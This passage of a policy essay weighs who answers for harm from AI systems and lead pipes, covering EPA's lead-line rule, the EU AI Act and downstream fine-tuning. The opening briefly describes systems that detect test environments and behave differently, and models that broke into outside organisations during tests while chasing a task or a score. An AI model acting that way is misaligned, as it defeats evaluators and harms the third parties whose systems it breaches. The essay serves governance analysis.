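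One of his examples comes from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made his digital organisms reproduce faster. After each mutation, his software paused, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test environment and stop reproducing there. They had no understanding of tests, so a system can pass a check and behave differently afterwards without anything like human cunning.

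Korzekwa's claim about evaluation is too strong for common faults. OpenAI's simulation typically forecast the rates of these faults to within a factor of about 1.5, and the company's tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. He still looks right about rare or concealed failures.

Events have strengthened Korzekwa's argument about harm before release. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real outside organisations' computer systems during tests, in some cases after testers had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Korzekwa worried mainly that an AI system would seek influence beyond its intended domain. Published accounts suggest that some of these models were instead pursuing an assigned task or a better score, but the organisations still suffered break-ins before any customer was involved.

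Similarly, a water treatment plant that stores chlorine gas can injure its neighbours if a tank leaks, even if its finished water is safe to drink. Testing the water would not reveal that danger, so somebody has to inspect the tanks. For AI, the equivalent is to secure the test environment before the first test, monitor the model during training, and evaluate early versions as well as the final one.

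Korzekwa chose not to propose a complete alternative, and he accepted that product safety rules could help alongside other measures. His objection is a good reason to start checking earlier, but it doesn't justify dropping the check before release.

### Who must replace a lead pipe

Some failures will get past every check, and somebody then has to fix them. A lead service line often runs past the curb stop, where most US utilities' responsibility ends, so the line can have two owners.

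EPA's 2024 rule requires most utilities to replace the lead lines under their control by 2037. A line counts as under a utility's control if the utility has the legal and physical access needed to replace all of it, whoever owns it. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), which represents utilities, is asking a federal appeals court to send the rule back to EPA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) filed a brief supporting AWWA. The Trump administration is defending the rule, although the Biden administration wrote it.

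#### The meaning of "control"

The Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA regulate public water systems, which include distribution facilities "under control of the operator". AWWA argues that a utility controls only what it owns. In a statement on its opening brief, AWWA (2025) warned that equating control with access would make a utility's responsibilities expand and contract "like an accordion" whenever an owner or tenant granted or withdrew permission.

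In their *Final Brief of Respondent-Intervenors* (2026), which defends EPA's rule, Newburgh Clean Water Project, NRDC and Sierra Club reply that Congress used the word "owned" elsewhere in the Act and could have done so here. They also point to Allentown, Pennsylvania, where a separate authority leases and operates the city's water system. They argue that if control meant ownership, pipes run by such an operator would fall outside federal drinking water law.

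The Allentown example is a serious problem for AWWA's definition, but it doesn't prove that EPA's is right. An authority that runs a city's pipes every day has continuing power over them, while a utility that gets permission to dig up one front garden has much less. The court could decide that control requires more than access but less than ownership.

The accordion is also less of a problem than AWWA suggests. If an owner agrees, the utility replaces the line and its duty for that line ends. If the owner refuses, the utility has to ask again only when the property changes hands. Galante-Johnson explains in *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements* that the utility need only show that it made a reasonable effort to get access.

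This flexibility makes the rule easier to defend but also weakens it. EPA's *LCRI Service Line Replacement Access* (2026) confirms that utilities determine whether they have access. The rule also doesn't require them to pay for replacing the privately owned part of a service line, so a family that can't afford its share may refuse the replacement and keep its lead pipe.

One physical reason to treat the line as a single pipe is that replacing only part of it reduces lead less than replacing all of it and can increase people's exposure. The rule therefore doesn't require replacements that would leave part of a lead line in place. If the court limited control to ownership, many lines with two owners might stay in the ground unless EPA rewrote the rule.

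#### The ten-year deadline

AWWA calls the deadline implausible because utilities across the country will need workers and materials at the same time. EPA based the deadline on replacement rates at utilities serving more than 10,000 people. The fastest replaced 144 lines a year per 1,000 connections. EPA chose the 95th percentile, 39 per 1,000, so that one exceptional utility would not set the standard.

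At that rate, a city with 100,000 connections replaces 3,900 lines a year. Replacing 30,000 lead lines would take about 7.7 years, and replacing 60,000 would take about 15.4. Ten years is enough if lead lines serve no more than 39 percent of connections, which EPA calculated would be true of at least 98 percent of systems. Utilities with more lead lines may take longer if they keep up the same rate.

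The 98 percent figure assumes that utilities will work at a speed that only about 1 in 20 of those in EPA's data had reached. AWWA argues that, at recent rates, 40 percent of systems would miss the deadline. But Newburgh Clean Water Project, NRDC and Sierra Club point out that most past programmes were voluntary or followed the slower 1991 requirement, so past rates don't show how fast utilities could work under a firm deadline. Utilities also have three years to prepare before the ten years begin. EPA's deadline rests on a forecast that has some evidence behind it but has not yet been tested nationally.

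The number of lead pipes is uncertain too. Daily Herald's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* reports that EPA's estimate has fallen from about 9 million to about 4 million. Part of the decrease comes from assuming that communities that submitted no data had no lead pipes. Galante-Johnson argues that having fewer pipes to replace makes the deadline easier to meet, but some of the pipes removed from the estimate may still exist.

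AWWA also objects to the cost, which it puts at more than $100 billion. EPA estimated the rule's cost at $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year and its health benefits at $13.5 billion to $25.1 billion. The two cost figures are not directly comparable, because AWWA's is a national total and EPA's is annual, but EPA's estimates would have to be very wrong for the costs to exceed the benefits.

#### The hearing

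Three judges heard the case on 30 September 2026. Kutzing and McProud, who advise utilities at the engineering firm CDM Smith, write in *Challenges to the LCRI* that nearly all the judges' questions concerned the meaning of "control" and that neither side seemed to have fully persuaded them. They guess that a ruling will come in spring 2027. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and the rule remains in effect in the meantime.

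### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. For example, a furniture shop that builds an assistant on another company's model and offers it under the shop's name would usually be both the provider and the deployer of that assistant, while the other company would be the provider of the model.

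Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. An ordinary returns assistant is not high-risk, but customers must still be told that they are talking to an AI system unless that is obvious.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, tests and documents the system, completes a conformity assessment, writes instructions | Assigns competent people to oversee the system |
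| During use | Collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system; reports serious incidents to the authorities | Stops using the system if it presents a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

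A provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties apply even if nobody finds a fault in the original test, so having a certificate doesn't excuse a provider from reporting. Much of the evidence is in the deployer's logs, so reporting works only if the two companies share it.

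A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that buys a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants takes over the provider's duties for that use. The original provider generally has to supply information and help, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

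Few of these high-risk duties bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until December 2027 a rejected job applicant can't rely on the Act's division of duties.

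Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider must also consider risks from development. This partly answers Korzekwa, but the Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company that built a dangerous model but never released it could therefore escape much of the Act.

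### Companies that modify other companies' models

A company that fine-tunes a model can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards. If only the original developer has duties, the model may pass every required check and become dangerous afterwards. Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss what to do about this in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

They consider regulating the companies that modify models directly. This puts the duty on whoever makes the change, but there are many such companies, and they are varied and often small. A regulator would struggle to find them all, and rules written for a frontier laboratory could overwhelm a five-person firm that had only trained a model to write in the style of its newsletter.

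Another option is to make the original developer reduce the risk from later changes, for example by restricting which modifications customers can make. A developer that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can screen the training examples and test the result. After publishing the weights, it can do little of this, so it has to put any restrictions in place beforehand.

Governments could also use lighter tools, such as voluntary guidance or clearer rules on when a modifying company must compensate people it harms. These cost less, but companies can ignore guidance, and compensation comes after the harm.

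Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that duties on the original developers will be necessary. They would consider directly regulating companies that modify models where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Starting with the original developers seems sensible, because one developer's precautions can cover thousands of modified versions. Regulators would still have to decide which modifications are serious enough to need separate rules.

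The European Commission's 2025 guidelines propose treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, and a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations would be 10,000 times too small to reach it. This spares small firms, but computation measures the size of a change better than its danger, since a short fine-tuning run can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

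### Whoever controls the change answers for it

The lawsuit over lead pipes and the European rules both suggest that whoever controls a change should answer for its effects. Europe's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, comes close to adopting this principle. It treats software as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss, such as a refund that a chatbot wrongly refused.

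#### A developer's update

Suppose a developer updates the model behind the furniture shop's assistant, and the assistant starts telling customers they have 30 days to return a mattress instead of 14. The shop has changed nothing. The developer chose the update, could have tested it on a range of shop policies, and can reverse it, so under the principle the developer is responsible.

If the developer offered a fixed, dated version and the shop accepted automatic updates to save money, the shop still had control over its own exposure. The customer who kept a mattress for 20 days dealt with the shop and has never heard of the developer, so it makes sense for the shop to compensate her and then try to recover the money from the developer. Whoever had control should usually bear the final cost, but the customer shouldn't have to work out who trained the model before she can complain.

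#### A deployer's fine-tuning

A deployer that fine-tunes a model to sound warmer chooses the examples and decides to release the result. If the new version gives more unsafe medical advice, the deployer should answer for it, especially if it never repeated the medical tests.

But fine-tuning may damage some models more than others, just as some water dissolves more lead from the same solder. Fine-tuning several other models on the same examples can help separate the effect of the examples from that of the model. If errors rise from 5 to 20 percent on the deployer's model but only from 5 to 7 percent on the others, the examples would seem to explain about 2 points of the increase, and the model's unusual fragility much of the other 13. The comparison is rough because models differ in many ways, but it is better evidence than either company's account of the other's mistakes.

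A developer that knows about such fragility should tell its customers. Otherwise, the deployer controls the change but cannot foresee its effect.

#### A user's misuse

A user who asks a model to write fraudulent emails controls the request and sends the emails, so he should answer for the fraud. But he may be anonymous, in another country or unable to pay. If he causes $1 billion of damage and owns $50,000, taking everything he owns would cover 0.005 percent of the damage.

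The developer and the deployer also controlled things that made the misuse easier or harder. The Florida school worker caused the contamination by mixing antifreeze with drinking water, but a working backflow preventer, which stops water from flowing backward, could have kept the antifreeze out of the bathrooms. Likewise, a developer can be held responsible for weak safeguards, and a deployer for giving an unknown user powerful tools, without either being guilty of the fraud.

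Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can remove the safeguards on his own computer, and neither company can intervene. Publication is the last step the developer controls, so if no one could repair or pay for the possible harm, the developer has to deal with it before publishing.

#### Changes that nobody controls

The principle doesn't help when no one in particular made the change. When Grok searched for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme, the relevant change was on the open web. When people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice, the change came from millions of users, mostly for understandable reasons. Somebody still has to notice such changes, and a duty to monitor, like the one the EU will place on providers of high-risk systems, fits these cases better because it applies whether or not anyone can identify who caused the change.
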